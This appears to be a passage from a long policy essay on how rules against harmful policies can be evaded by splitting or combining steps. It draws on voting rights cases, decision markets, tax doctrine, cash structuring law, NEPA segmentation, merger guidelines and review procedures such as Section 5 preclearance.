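Under a results test, victims don't have to prove what officials intended, and the test covers methods that nobody foresaw. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act doesn't mention citywide elections or counties split among districts, but for decades people could use it to challenge both.

Choosing a baseline is harder. Karlan points out that some white voters in any state can elect the candidates they want and others can't, so the result of comparing minority voters with "other" voters depends on which others are chosen. Under *Callais*, a state can leave Black Democrats with no chance of winning as long as it creates no districts for white Democrats either. Karlan would instead compare the present map with a reasonable alternative, but a defender of *Callais* could reply that people would then just argue over which alternatives are reasonable.

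A test of effects also catches many harmless policies. A flat fee of $100 a year takes 0.2% of a richer resident's income and 0.67% of a poorer resident's, so almost any flat charge for garbage collection or parking would have an unequal effect. The training program also has an unequal effect because only poorer residents benefit from it. To avoid this, the test would have to apply only to serious losses of a protected interest, and someone would still have to consider the policy's justification.

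Another objection is that officials may start deciding by group to avoid being sued. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion to captain. The pass rate was 64% for white candidates and 37.5% for Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for them by five to four, because the city had acted on race without strong evidence that it would have lost the suit it feared. Louisiana faced a similar conflict between two lawsuits. Officials probably feel less of this pressure when the protected interest doesn't depend on group membership. For example, a city could count everyone who loses a home against their will, without asking about race or income.

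### The search for a less harmful alternative

Employment law deals with harmless inequalities in three steps. The worker first shows that a practice has an unequal effect. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer shows this, the worker can still win by identifying a less unequal alternative that would serve the employer's purpose but that the employer refuses to adopt.

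Alabama once required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41% of women and fewer than 1% of men. The state argued that guards need to be strong, but the Supreme Court replied in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) that the state could test strength directly. Comparing a rule with a more direct way to achieve its stated purpose can expose a pretext without proof of motive, because someone who really wants strong guards has little reason to refuse a strength test.

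To search for alternatives to a state's district map, a researcher can give a computer program the state's criteria, such as equal populations, compact shapes and few divided counties, and have it draw thousands or millions of maps that satisfy them. If nearly all of these maps have more majority-Black districts than the state's map, the criteria alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

But someone still has to choose the baseline. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), an earlier Alabama case, a program had drawn two million maps without using race, and none contained two majority-Black districts. The challengers had drawn eleven maps that did. Alabama's single majority-Black district was therefore normal for a race-blind map, but one fewer than was possible. The Court refused to make the race-blind average the only test and ruled for the challengers. In *Callais*, it required challengers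 to find an alternative map without using race, which Kagan says defeats the purpose of looking for a majority-Black district.

Each additional aim the alternative has to meet also makes the search harder. Suppose a program finds 10,000 maps that are fairer to minority voters, and each additional aim rules out 90% of those that remain. After four aims, only one map is left, and a fifth will probably eliminate it. A state that can add aims after seeing the challengers' map can keep adding them until that map fails. A court could prevent this by holding the state to the aims it published before drawing its map, but a careful state would then publish a long list of aims.

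### Which alternative should the city compare?

If the city copied the *Callais* rule, a challenge to the withdrawal of services would fail because no harmless policy in the example serves the city's aim of raising mean income as well as the withdrawal does. The withdrawal raises mean income by about $2,800, and training raises it by $1,000. The harm and the measured gain are nearly the same thing, just as in Kagan's example winning every seat for Republicans was nearly the same thing as leaving Black voters without a district.

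The comparison works only if the court ignores any gains that come from the harm, as the counterfactual test proposed earlier requires. The withdrawal then has no gains that count, so training serves the aim better and the court should reject the withdrawal.

However, a sponsor may have a separate aim. Suppose the engineer wants to save $45 million a year. A challenger could use a forecasting model to generate 10,000 budgets that save at least as much and estimate how many people each would displace. If 9,500 of them would displace fewer than 200 people, the engineer would have to explain why he chose one that displaces 9,000. If every budget that saves $45 million would displace thousands, the council would have to decide whether the savings justify the displacement.

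### A results test for market-chosen policies

The city would need a measure of the protected interest to apply a results test before a policy becomes law. Wickham's proposed veto market already had one in the price of the old token, which showed what its holders stood to lose. Secure housing has no such price. Counting only forced evictions would be too narrow, and counting everyone who moved would count against policies that helped people find better jobs elsewhere. An equal vote is even harder to measure, as *Callais* shows.

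The city would also need a baseline, and decision markets have an advantage over courts in providing one. A second pair of markets could estimate how many people would lose their homes with and without the policy. The difference is the harm attributable to the policy. The city might refuse any policy that would displace at least 50 more people than the status quo, whatever its effect on income.

Forecasts of harm can be badly wrong even when nobody manipulates them. A federal court found that Alabama's redrawn district would give Black voters' preferred candidates "zero chance" of winning. One of those candidates, Shomari Figures, won it, though in an unusually good year for his party.

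Decision markets can also be manipulated, because they refund all trades on a policy that the government doesn't adopt. Suppose no one would be displaced under the status quo, and a contract pays one cent for every person displaced if services stop. Stopping them would displace 9,000 people, so the contract would be worth $90, and a price of 50 cents or more blocks the policy. A landlord who expects to make $5 million from the emptied district offers contracts at 40 cents. Traders who know the truth would gladly buy at that price, but they have no financial reason to bid 50 cents, because the city would then reject the policy and they would only get their money back. If the landlord sells 10,000 contracts and the policy passes, he loses $896,000 on them and still comes out more than $4 million ahead. If buyers want more contracts than he can afford to sell, he can stop selling, let the price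 rise and collect his refund.

A tenants' group could block the policy by bidding the price above 50 cents, and the refund would make this almost free. But someone who disliked the training program could block it just as cheaply by the same method, as long as he could outspend the traders betting against him. Hanson's rule that a price must hold for two weeks would make blocking more expensive in both cases without removing the incentive.

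The incentive exists because nobody can settle a bet on the harm of a policy that never takes effect. The city could adopt a few blocked policies at random so that accurate forecasters got paid, but doing so would drive people from their homes. It could instead have independent experts estimate the harm of each blocked policy and use their estimates to settle the bets. Traders would then be forecasting the experts' opinion, and a proposer would have reason to influence the experts.

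## What can be done when each policy is permitted but the sequence does forbidden harm?

Suppose the city rejects any policy that decision markets predict will displace more than 1,000 people. The proposal to withdraw water and buses would displace 9,000, so the city rejects it. Its sponsor then proposes withdrawing services from one small area at a time, displacing 900 people with each proposal. Every proposal is within the limit, but together nine of them displace 8,100 people.

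Policies that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. If the city closes a district's clinic, most residents can take a bus to the hospital, and about 100 people move away. If it cancels the bus instead, residents still have the clinic, and about 100 leave. If it does both, 3,000 leave. A limit that compares each proposal with the city's present state doesn't prevent harms that add up, but it works fairly well against harmful combinations.

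### A baseline that moves

Hanson's rule compares each new proposal with the status quo. Once a policy passes, it becomes part of that status quo, so traders judge the next proposal against a city that has already changed.

| Service cuts adopted | Poorer residents left | Mean income | Displaced by the latest cut | Displaced since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | $43,000 | 0 | 0 |
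| 1 | 19,100 | about $43,250 | 900 | 900 |
| 5 | 15,500 | about $44,320 | 900 | 4,500 |
| 9 | 11,900 | about $45,470 | 900 | 8,100 |

A rule that lets each policy displace at most c people lets n policies displace up to n × c, and it doesn't limit n. The incentive also grows as the cuts continue, from a $254 gain in mean income for the first to $296 for the ninth, because each departure affects the average more as the population shrinks.

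Under Hanson's illustrative fee and reward, a proposer would earn $900,000 from one large policy but $8.1 million from splitting it into nine small ones. Auctioning a few proposal slots would help discourage this, since the proposer would have to win nine of them.

Each policy must beat the status quo by a set margin, so a sponsor can't split a policy into very small ones. If that margin were $100, a policy that raised mean income only by removing poorer residents would have to remove at least 356 of them. A rule that no policy may displace more than 300 people would therefore block every such proposal. But a sponsor could get around the rule by adding displacement to a policy with a real benefit, such as a road that raises incomes and destroys 300 people's homes.

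A moving baseline works better against the combination of closing the clinic and canceling the bus. If the city cancels the bus first, traders forecast the effect of closing the clinic in a city without the bus and expect another 2,900 people to leave, which exceeds the limit. This protection fails if the city puts both proposals to the markets in the same month. If traders see only a 10% chance that the city will cancel the bus, they expect closing the clinic to displace about 380 people (90% of 100 plus 10% of 2,900). Traders in the other market reason the same way, and both policies pass. The city can prevent this by deciding on one proposal before reopening the market on the other.

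It is harder to deal with a combination that does no harm until some later event, such as a change of government.

### The Frankenstate

The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele argues in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013) that a government can assemble an unaccountable system from parts that each exist in some respectable democracy. An inspector with a checklist of good institutions can approve every part and miss how they work together. Her *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* makes the related complaint that constitutional consultants say each constitution must suit its own time and place but don't act on this.

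Her main example was Hungary, where the Fidesz party won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and could then replace the constitution without any other party's votes. When foreign critics objected to one of its laws, the government often pointed to a similar law elsewhere in Europe.

Hungary's 2011 election law combined rules used in other countries. It fills some seats from districts and others from party lists, as Germany does. Each district goes to the candidate with the most votes, even without a majority, as in Britain. The governing party drew the districts, as in many American states. In 2014, Fidesz received 45% of the list vote and 133 of the 199 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority.

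In another combination, the new constitution let a three-member Budget Council veto the budget and let the president dissolve parliament if it had not passed one by March 31. Other democracies have budget watchdogs, presidents who can dissolve parliament, and officials with long terms. In Hungary, Fidesz and its allies chose the officials, who could have used these powers to bring down a later government run by their opponents. Nobody had reason to use the powers that way while Fidesz held office, so a trader forecasting the next year's events would have predicted no harm from them.

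One objection is that every constitution is an unusual combination of borrowed parts, so an opponent of any reform could call the result monstrous. Some British election results have also been more lopsided than Hungary's in 2014. In 2024, Labour won 63% of the seats in the House of Commons with 34% of the vote. But a British government's successor can repeal its laws by a simple majority. In Hungary, two-thirds of parliament could amend the constitution and pass laws on many subjects that only another two-thirds majority could change. The same kind of electoral advantage therefore gave the winning party much more power in Hungary.

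Some of the Hungarian measures were also unlawful when judged individually. The government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, and the European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that this was unlawful age discrimination. Inspecting laws one at a time therefore caught at least one violation. Fidesz's two-thirds majority may also explain more of what happened than any clever combination of rules does.

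Scheppele's argument is more convincing as a criticism of checklists than as a test a court could apply. A court would need to ask about the whole system, such as whether a majority of voters could replace the government and whether the new government could then govern. A drafter could not answer that question by citing Germany as precedent for one clause and Britain for another.

### Combining the steps of a tax plan

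*Ramsay* allowed British judges to consider the steps of a single tax plan together. American courts decide which steps belong together under the step transaction doctrine. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D, and stops at B and C only to change the tax. A court may ignore the stops. Judges have generally used one of three tests:

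- Under the binding commitment test, they combine the steps if the taxpayer was legally committed to the later steps when she took the first one. They seldom use this test.
- Under the end result test, they combine the steps if she intended from the start to reach a particular result and each step was part of the plan.
- Under the mutual interdependence test, they combine the steps if one would have been pointless without the others.

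In *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, landowners sold three parcels to the Trust for Public Land, a conservation charity, at below market value and claimed the difference as a charitable gift. The tax authority argued that the sales were interdependent. The US Tax Court disagreed and let the landowners keep their deductions, because the charity had an option on each parcel and could have bought any of them without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided.

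The nine service cuts would probably not meet any of the three tests. Nobody can bind a market to approve the later cuts, so there is no binding commitment. Each cut raises mean income on its own, so none would be pointless without the others. A court might use the end result test against a landlord who had written down a plan for all nine, but not against nine engineers who had never met. Courts also consider how much time passed between the steps, according to the tax law firm Wood LLP, so even the landlord might avoid the test by waiting between cuts.

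### Cash deposits just under the limit

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a bank knows that one person has made several deposits on the same day, it has to add them up, so two deposits of $6,000 require a report. Someone could still avoid a report by depositing $9,000 every day for a month. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* therefore makes it a crime to split transactions "for the purpose of evading" the report.

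A drug dealer who deposits $9,000 in cash every day to avoid a report commits a crime, but a restaurant that makes identical deposits because it takes in $9,000 a day does not, so prosecutors have to prove why the deposits were made. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000. After learning that a large cash payment would be reported, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) because the government had not proved he knew that splitting the money was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

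The maximum prison term rises from five years to ten if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

When a city decides whether to adopt a policy, it can add up the harm from several policies without asking whether their proposers had a common plan. It makes sense to require intent before sending someone to prison, but a city that refuses to adopt a policy isn't punishing anyone.

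### Splitting a project

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to report on the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. A project with insignificant effects needs much less study, so a builder may want to divide a large project into small ones, which lawyers call segmentation. Regulations dating from 1978 told agencies not to make effects look insignificant by breaking a project into parts, and to consider small effects that add up over time. The White House council responsible for these regulations withdrew them through an interim rule in early 2025 and a final rule in January 2026 (Global ELR, *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, 2026).

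The US Supreme Court also narrowed the required study in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways wrote a 3,600-page report but did not fully analyze the extra drilling in the basin or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court held that the board should have, because both were foreseeable.

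The Supreme Court reversed. It held that an agency must study the effects of the project it is reviewing, including effects that appear later or farther away, such as polluted water flowing downstream. The agency does not have to study other projects "separate in time or place", even if they would not happen without the railway. The Court added that the board had no power over drilling or refining. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board had no authority to reject the railway because of what other people would do with the oil.

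The Court said judges should accept an agency's reasonable decision about whether closely related projects, such as a ski resort and houses built next to it at the same time, are one project or two. The case itself was not about segmentation, because nobody had split the railway into pieces.

Two months later, the federal appeals court in Washington applied the decision to a gas pipeline from Texas to Mexico. The D.C. Circuit (2025) described the proposed pipeline as "completely contiguous", but the federal energy regulator had analyzed only the 1,000 feet that cross the border, about 0.1% of the American section. It had left out the 155 miles of pipe leading to the crossing because they lay entirely within Texas. Mallen, Das and colleagues (2025) report in *DC Circuit Embraces Seven County in FERC Pipeline Review Proceeding* that the court upheld the regulator's approval.

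NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 32 NEPA cases in 2025. Four included claims that an agency had improperly separated related projects, and the agencies won all four. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises developers, finds in *One Year After Seven County* (2026) that agencies won more than 80% of the cases it examined. Some still lost because they left out obviously adjacent projects or did not analyze cumulative effects at all. WilmerHale expects such losses to become rarer because agencies' new procedures no longer expressly require that analysis. In *After Cumulative Effects*, Paterson (2026) objects that the Supreme Court now asks who has jurisdiction instead of what is foreseeable.

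The Court had practical reasons for a narrower inquiry. The board approved the railway in December 2021, and construction had not begun by May 2025. If opponents can demand a study of everything that might follow from a railway, they can delay the project almost indefinitely without showing that it breaks any environmental law. The argument about authority is also reasonable where several agencies share the work. But it doesn't apply to the city, because the same markets decide every service cut and the same council can stop all of the cuts.

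### Buying a market one rival at a time

Competition regulators measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the two federal antitrust agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises this index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. When a firm with share a buys a rival with share b, the index rises by 2ab, so a firm with 20% of the market that buys a rival with 1% adds 40 points. The firm could make 30 such purchases and reach 50% of the market, adding 2,070 points in total, without any single purchase adding more than 98.

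The 2023 guidelines deal with this by letting the agencies examine a whole series of acquisitions when a merger is part of one, using the firm's past deals and plans as evidence. That year, the Federal Trade Commission sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners, which had bought more than a dozen medical practices in Texas. A federal judge let the case against the company proceed in 2024.

After the change of administration, the heads of both agencies said in February 2025 that they would keep using the guidelines, while calling them "not perfect", according to Reed Smith's *New FTC and DOJ leadership somewhat surprisingly sticks with 2023 merger guidelines*. The Global Legal Post's *United States market insights* also describes them as retained. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and the agencies can only examine deals they know about. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* reports that a court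 struck down a more demanding notification form in February 2026, and that the agencies have asked for comments on deals that firms may structure to avoid notification.

### Four remedies for a policy market

The city could limit the total harm by measuring it from a fixed date, setting a budget for it, counting recent policies together, or periodically reviewing everything it has adopted. The table shows what would happen if proposers submitted the nine service cuts as fast as each remedy allowed.

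| Remedy | What the city does | What happens to the nine cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per policy | Refuses any policy that displaces over 1,000 people | All pass, displacing 8,100 |
| Fixed baseline | Refuses any policy that leaves fewer than 19,000 poorer residents | One passes, displacing 900 |
| Cumulative budget | Refuses any policy that takes total displacement by policies above 1,000 | One passes, displacing 900 |
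| Look-back window | Refuses any policy that takes displacement over the past five years above 1,000 | One passes every five years, displacing 8,100 over 40 years |
| Periodic review | Examines all policies together every five years and can repeal them | All may pass before the first review |

A fixed baseline is the simplest remedy, since the city only has to count its poorer residents. But that number also changes for reasons unrelated to policy. If a factory closes and 1,500 poorer people leave to find work, 18,500 remain. The city would have to reject the training program, which displaces nobody, because the number would still be below the floor of 19,000. If 5,000 poorer workers moved in instead, policies could drive out 6,000 poorer residents before the city reached that floor.

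A cumulative budget avoids this by counting only the displacement each policy causes. The second pair of markets suggested earlier could forecast that displacement, since the factory closure affects both forecasts equally. But suppose the first service cut uses 900 of the 1,000, and an engineer then proposes a flood barrier that would protect 5,000 homes and require 150 people to move. The city would have to refuse the barrier because an earlier, worse policy had used most of the budget. A landlord could even use up the budget to block a project he disliked.

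The council could reduce this problem by holding part of the budget in reserve for emergencies, or by considering each year's proposals together and choosing those that do the most good per person displaced. "Good" would have to exclude gains that come from the displacement itself, or the service cuts would rank well. The council could also restore some of the budget when a policy makes people's homes more secure. But then a sponsor could offset evicting one group by giving better leases to another, and the people evicted might reasonably object that other people's leases don't compensate them.

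Proposers who never coordinated may also think a budget unfair. The engineer who submits the second cut did the same thing as the engineer who submitted the first, but only the first cut is approved. The unfairness is small, because the second engineer loses a fee and some work, while another 900 people would lose their homes if her cut were approved too. Refunding her fee would remove most of the unfairness.

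A budget based on forecasts will also miss harms too small for traders to notice. If 200 policies each displace 20 people and the markets forecast zero for each, 4,000 people leave and none of them count against the budget. The city could correct the budget afterwards by counting the people who moved, but it would need a good way to tell which of them left because of a policy.

With a look-back window, old displacement eventually stops counting, so later proposers get another chance. A limit of 1,000 every five years allows an average of 200 a year indefinitely. That may be acceptable in a city that has to build roads and replace old housing. But a patient sponsor also knows exactly how long to wait. A bank's duty to add up cash deposits, for example, covers only one day, which is why Congress also needed the law against deliberately splitting deposits. A longer window is harder to wait out,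 but it blocks more good policies.

Periodic review can catch harms that the other remedies miss. Reviewers can compare the city with its condition ten years earlier, notice 200 tiny harms, and ask what a combination of powers would allow a future government to do. They can start from a visible harm, such as an emptying district, and work backwards to the policies behind it. Testing every combination of policies in the abstract would be hopeless, since a city that adopted 30 policies a year would have 150 after five years, which make 11,175 pairs.

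They also don't always need to decide which policy is to blame. Closing the clinic and canceling the bus together drove out 3,000 people. Reversing either decision would remove the cause of most of the harm, so the council can choose whichever is cheaper to reverse. When the harm comes from nine separate service cuts, reversing one helps only the 900 people it affected, and by then many of them will have new homes and jobs elsewhere. Review therefore works best alongside a budget that stops most of the harm in advance.

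Even this combination would only weakly protect an equal vote. A party that had gained control through a series of small changes could appoint the reviewers or ignore them, as a government with Fidesz's majority could have done. The city would do better to require approval for each change to voting rules, before it takes effect, from a body that the current majority cannot appoint.

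## Who should look for evasions, and what should they have to prove?

Between 1965 and 2013, the United States required approval of this kind in places with a history of keeping Black voters from the polls. The federal government did the reviewing, so a state's majority could not choose its own reviewers. Tax authorities instead consult panels of experts, pay informants, or require the sellers of avoidance schemes to report them. These procedures differ in who searches for evasions, when they search, who has to prove what, and who pays.

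### Permission before the change

Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act at first applied to the places where the Act had suspended literacy tests, and Congress added others in 1970 and 1975. By 2004, it covered nearly all of nine states and parts of seven others, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Voting Rights Enforcement and Reauthorization* (2006). A covered government had to submit every change to its voting rules, from a new district map to a relocated polling place, to the attorney general or a federal court in Washington, and show that the change would not discriminate by race and was not meant to.

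The change could not take effect in the meantime. The attorney general had 60 days to object, and if he did nothing, the change could go ahead. A government that met an objection could keep its old rule, write another, or ask the court to consider the matter afresh. The Department of Justice's *About Section 5 Of The Voting Rights Act* reports that well over 99% of changes went to the attorney general, a much cheaper route than a lawsuit.

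In an ordinary lawsuit, voters have to find the change, hire lawyers and prove discrimination, often while the new rule is already in force. Oklahoma's twelve-day registration window lasted 23 years under that system. The Supreme Court said in 1966 that Congress meant Section 5 to shift "the advantage of time and inertia" to the victims. A state also could not hide a change in a long submission, because the Court held that a change the state had not clearly identified did not become valid when the 60 days ran out.

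| Period | Submissions | Objections | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1974 | 1,542 | 219 | 14.2% |
| 1975–1981 | 13,874 | 429 | 3.1% |
| 1982–2004 | 101,641 | 752 | 0.7% |

In the last period, reviewers read about 135 submissions for each one they refused. The review may have become a waste of time, or states may have learned which changes not to try. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights declined to choose between these explanations, and the figures alone can't show which is right. The count of refusals also leaves out changes that states withdrew after the department asked questions.

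Reviewers judged a change's effect by comparing it with the rule it replaced. In *Beer v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a change had a discriminatory effect only if it made minority voters worse off. Black residents made up about 45% of New Orleans, but the city could adopt a council map with only one district where most voters were Black, because the old map had none. In 2000, the Court decided that even a deliberately discriminatory map could pass, as long as the officials who drew it did not intend to make minority voters worse off than before. Congress reversed that decision in 2006. Comparing a change with the existing rule is relatively simple, but it preserves existing unfairness.

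Putting the burden of proof on the state gave the reviewers a lot of leverage. In *Miller v. Johnson* (1995), the Supreme Court found that the Justice Department had rejected Georgia's maps to get as many majority-Black districts as possible, which Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act did not require. It was harder to correct the department's error when it wrongly allowed a change, because nobody could appeal a decision not to object. Voters could still challenge the change in an ordinary lawsuit.

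### What happened after *Shelby County*

Before the Court ruled on the procedure, Chief Justice John Roberts had warned that Section 5 "imposes current burdens and must be justified by current needs", as Legal News (2012) reports. He noted that the gap between white and Black voter registration in covered states had shrunk to single digits. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Court ruled five to four that Congress could not keep using a formula based on data from the 1960s and 1970s to choose which places Section 5 covered. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg compared this in her dissent to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. The Court did not strike down Section 5 itself, but Congress has not passed a new formula, so the requirement now applies only where a court orders it.

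Texas gives the clearest comparison because its law requiring voters to show one of a few kinds of photo identification went through both procedures. In 2012, a federal court blocked the law under Section 5 because the state had not shown that it would leave minority voters no worse off. Within hours of *Shelby County*, Texas announced that it would enforce the law. Voters sued, and in July 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the law had a discriminatory effect and ordered a remedy before the November election. By then, Texas had enforced the law for three years.

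Researchers disagree about the overall effect on turnout. *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2021) found no significant fall in Black and Hispanic turnout relative to white turnout in the places that Section 5 had covered. *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout, 2008–2022* (Morris and Grange, 2024) used later elections and found the racial gap growing almost twice as fast in those places as in similar places elsewhere. Both could be right, since campaigners may have offset the first new restrictions by working harder to get people to vote, in which case turnout would understate the burden. *Voter Purges After Shelby* (Feder and Miller, 2020) examined officials' actions and found that formerly covered places increased the rate at which they removed people from the rolls by 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points. Some of those removals were surely legitimate, because voters die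 and move away.

### Making the designers report their own schemes

A less intrusive procedure lets people go ahead but makes them disclose what they are doing. Since 2004, anyone in Britain who designs or sells certain kinds of tax avoidance scheme has had to describe each new one to HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which its users must put on their tax returns. The law identifies schemes by "hallmarks", such as features typical of disguised pay, so a promoter can't escape the duty just by inventing a new scheme.

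Promoters disclosed 2,289 schemes in the first eight years, and HMRC used the disclosures to initiate 93 changes to tax law, according to the National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012). Many later schemes were variations designed to get around those changes. Most tax experts the auditors consulted thought there were fewer opportunities for avoidance and the large accountancy firms had become less active. Small specialist firms had taken over much of the trade.

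Disclosure left the burden of proof with HMRC. A scheme's user could keep the tax advantage until HMRC showed that the scheme did not work, and investigators often had to wait more than 18 months just for the tax returns. HMRC won 51 of the 60 avoidance cases that courts decided after April 2010, but it still had 41,000 open cases involving individuals and small companies.

Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013) reports that annual disclosures of tax avoidance schemes fell from 587 in 2004–05 to 77 in the year to September 2013. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Tax Avoidance* (2019), a minister said disclosures had fallen by more than 95% since 2005–06 and took this as a sign that the market had shrunk. A later answer on Parallel Parliament put the total since 2014 at just over 60 schemes.

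Fewer disclosures can mean fewer schemes or more concealment. Between 2007 and 2012, HMRC opened 365 enquiries into suspected failures to disclose. It found no failure in most of them and imposed 11 penalties of £5,000. A promoter could avoid a penalty by getting a lawyer's opinion that the scheme did not need disclosing. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) counted only 20 to 30 remaining suspected promoters, which supports the minister's view. But respondents to the consultation complained that promoters still ignored the duty to disclose. TaxWatch's *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024) found no sign that any promoter had been prosecuted in the previous five years.

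The government has since become stricter. HMRC's *Tackling promoters of marketed tax avoidance* describes a ban on promoting arrangements with no realistic prospect of success, and a power for HMRC to impose disclosure penalties without applying to a court. The government also proposed making failure to disclose a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. Many advisers objected that the hallmarks were too vague for a criminal offence, and that honest firms would report harmless arrangements to be safe.

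The United States has a similar system of "reportable transactions". Taxpayers describe them on a form with their returns, and advisers must report them and keep lists of clients. The strictest duties apply to transactions that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has "listed" as abusive. The IRS had listed about 30 types by the end of 2004 and has added only a few since. In 2022, a federal appeals court set aside one of its listings because the IRS had not first asked for public comment, the same mistake that led a court to strike down the Treasury's regulation in the *Liberty Global* case.

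A policy market already publishes the text of each proposal, so a disclosure rule would have to require other information. The city could require sponsors to report their financial interests, related proposals, and any forecast they hold of how many people would leave. A hallmark could cover every policy whose gain comes partly from a change in who counts as a resident. It would flag the withdrawal of services and the $20,000 buyout for reviewers without settling whether either was an evasion.

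### A panel that has almost always agreed with the tax authority

Before HMRC can cancel a tax advantage under Britain's general anti-abuse rule (GAAR), it usually has to consult an advisory panel. Three members consider the written case and normally give their opinion within 60 days of receiving all the material, according to ICAS's *Dirty dozen*. They say whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action, or that they can't tell. A court must take their opinion into account but does not have to follow it. HMRC has to prove that the arrangement was abusive.

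A minister said in 2019 that every case so far had gone in HMRC's favour. By June 2022, the panel had published 19 opinions, at least 80% of them on contrived ways of paying people, according to Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022). The panel has continued to reject arrangements, including an inheritance tax plan in HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026* (2026) and disguised pay in HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026).

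HMRC's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* states that HMRC's commissioners appoint the panel's members, which might lead a critic to suspect bias. But HMRC also chooses which cases to send and has good reason to send the easy ones, so the record is weak evidence of how the panel would treat a doubtful case. Tax Adviser similarly complains that nineteen such similar opinions give advisers little guidance on where the boundary lies.

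The panel is more impressive as a way to save work. By 2021, HMRC had used the panel's opinions to issue more than 3,700 notices to taxpayers, about 200 for each published opinion. Similarly, if a city's reviewers rejected one service cut, the city could apply that decision to the next eight unless a sponsor showed a relevant difference.

### Paying people who come forward

Since 2006, American law has required the IRS to pay informants between 15% and 30% of what it collects because of their information, if the amount in dispute exceeds $2 million. The program has paid more than $1 billion in awards and brought in more than $6 billion. In 2012, it paid $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker who had revealed how the bank helped Americans hide money in Switzerland and had served a prison sentence for his own part in it.

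An informant pays nothing if the IRS collects nothing, but the larger awards have typically taken more than ten years, because the IRS has to finish its audit, win any appeals and collect the money first. The sums recovered also don't show how much the IRS would have found on its own.

Rewards work best when an insider knows something an auditor doesn't, such as the existence of a hidden account. Anyone can read a proposal to cut off the water, so a policy market would mostly need to pay for analysis instead. It would also have no recovered tax to fund the rewards, because stopping a harmful policy keeps people in their homes but brings no money into the treasury.

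| Procedure | Who searches | When | Who has to prove what | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 approval | Federal reviewers | Before the change takes effect | The state, that the change does not discriminate | The state and the federal government |
| Ordinary voting rights suit | Voters or the federal government | Usually afterwards | The challenger, that the change is unlawful | The challenger, who may recover costs by winning |
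| British disclosure rules | Promoters report, HMRC investigates | When the scheme goes on sale | HMRC, that the scheme fails | Promoters and HMRC |
| British advisory panel | HMRC | After people have used the scheme | HMRC, that the scheme is abusive | HMRC |
| American tax rewards | Informants | Usually years afterwards | Usually the taxpayer, that the IRS is wrong about the tax owed | The IRS, from what it collects |

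### Betting that a flaw will be fixed

Hanson's design includes a procedure for catching mistakes in the metric. After the markets approve a proposal under today's definition of welfare, another market would estimate its effect on welfare as representatives will define it in, say, a year. If traders clearly forecast harm under the future definition, the proposal fails. Someone who notices a flaw in the metric can therefore bet that the representatives will agree and fix it. Hanson accepts that this may give extra power to representatives who privately know which changes are coming.

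Suppose the city's council might correct its measure of mean income by dividing total income by the original 100,000 residents instead of by those who remain. The withdrawal of services would then score $41,650, below the status quo of $43,000. If traders see a 50% chance of this correction, they forecast about $43,700, halfway between $41,650 and the uncorrected $45,800. That is still above the status quo, so there is no veto. The forecast falls below the status quo only if the chance of a correction exceeds about 67%.

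The result also depends on which fix traders expect. If the council counted displaced residents at their old incomes, the withdrawal would score exactly $43,000. Traders could be certain of that fix and still forecast no harm, so the veto would not block the policy. If the council instead added a ban to the list, as it did after each earlier evasion, the metric would not change.

The person who spots the flaw may not earn anything either, because the exchange refunds her bets if they bring about a veto. The city could avoid this with a contract that pays $1 if the council votes within a year that the policy defeats the purpose of an existing ban. The council can hold that vote whether or not the policy takes effect. If she buys 50,000 contracts at 10 cents, publishes her analysis and sells at 80 cents, she makes $35,000. But a false alarm could raise the price for a while, and a council that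 wants the poorer residents gone would vote no.

### How large must a reward be?

A direct reward would be simpler. Suppose that examining a proposal properly costs $20,000 and that 5% of proposals are real evasions. On average, a challenger has to examine 20 proposals to find one, which costs $400,000. She will do so only if the reward is larger than that. If the court recognizes 80% of the real evasions she brings, the reward must exceed $500,000.

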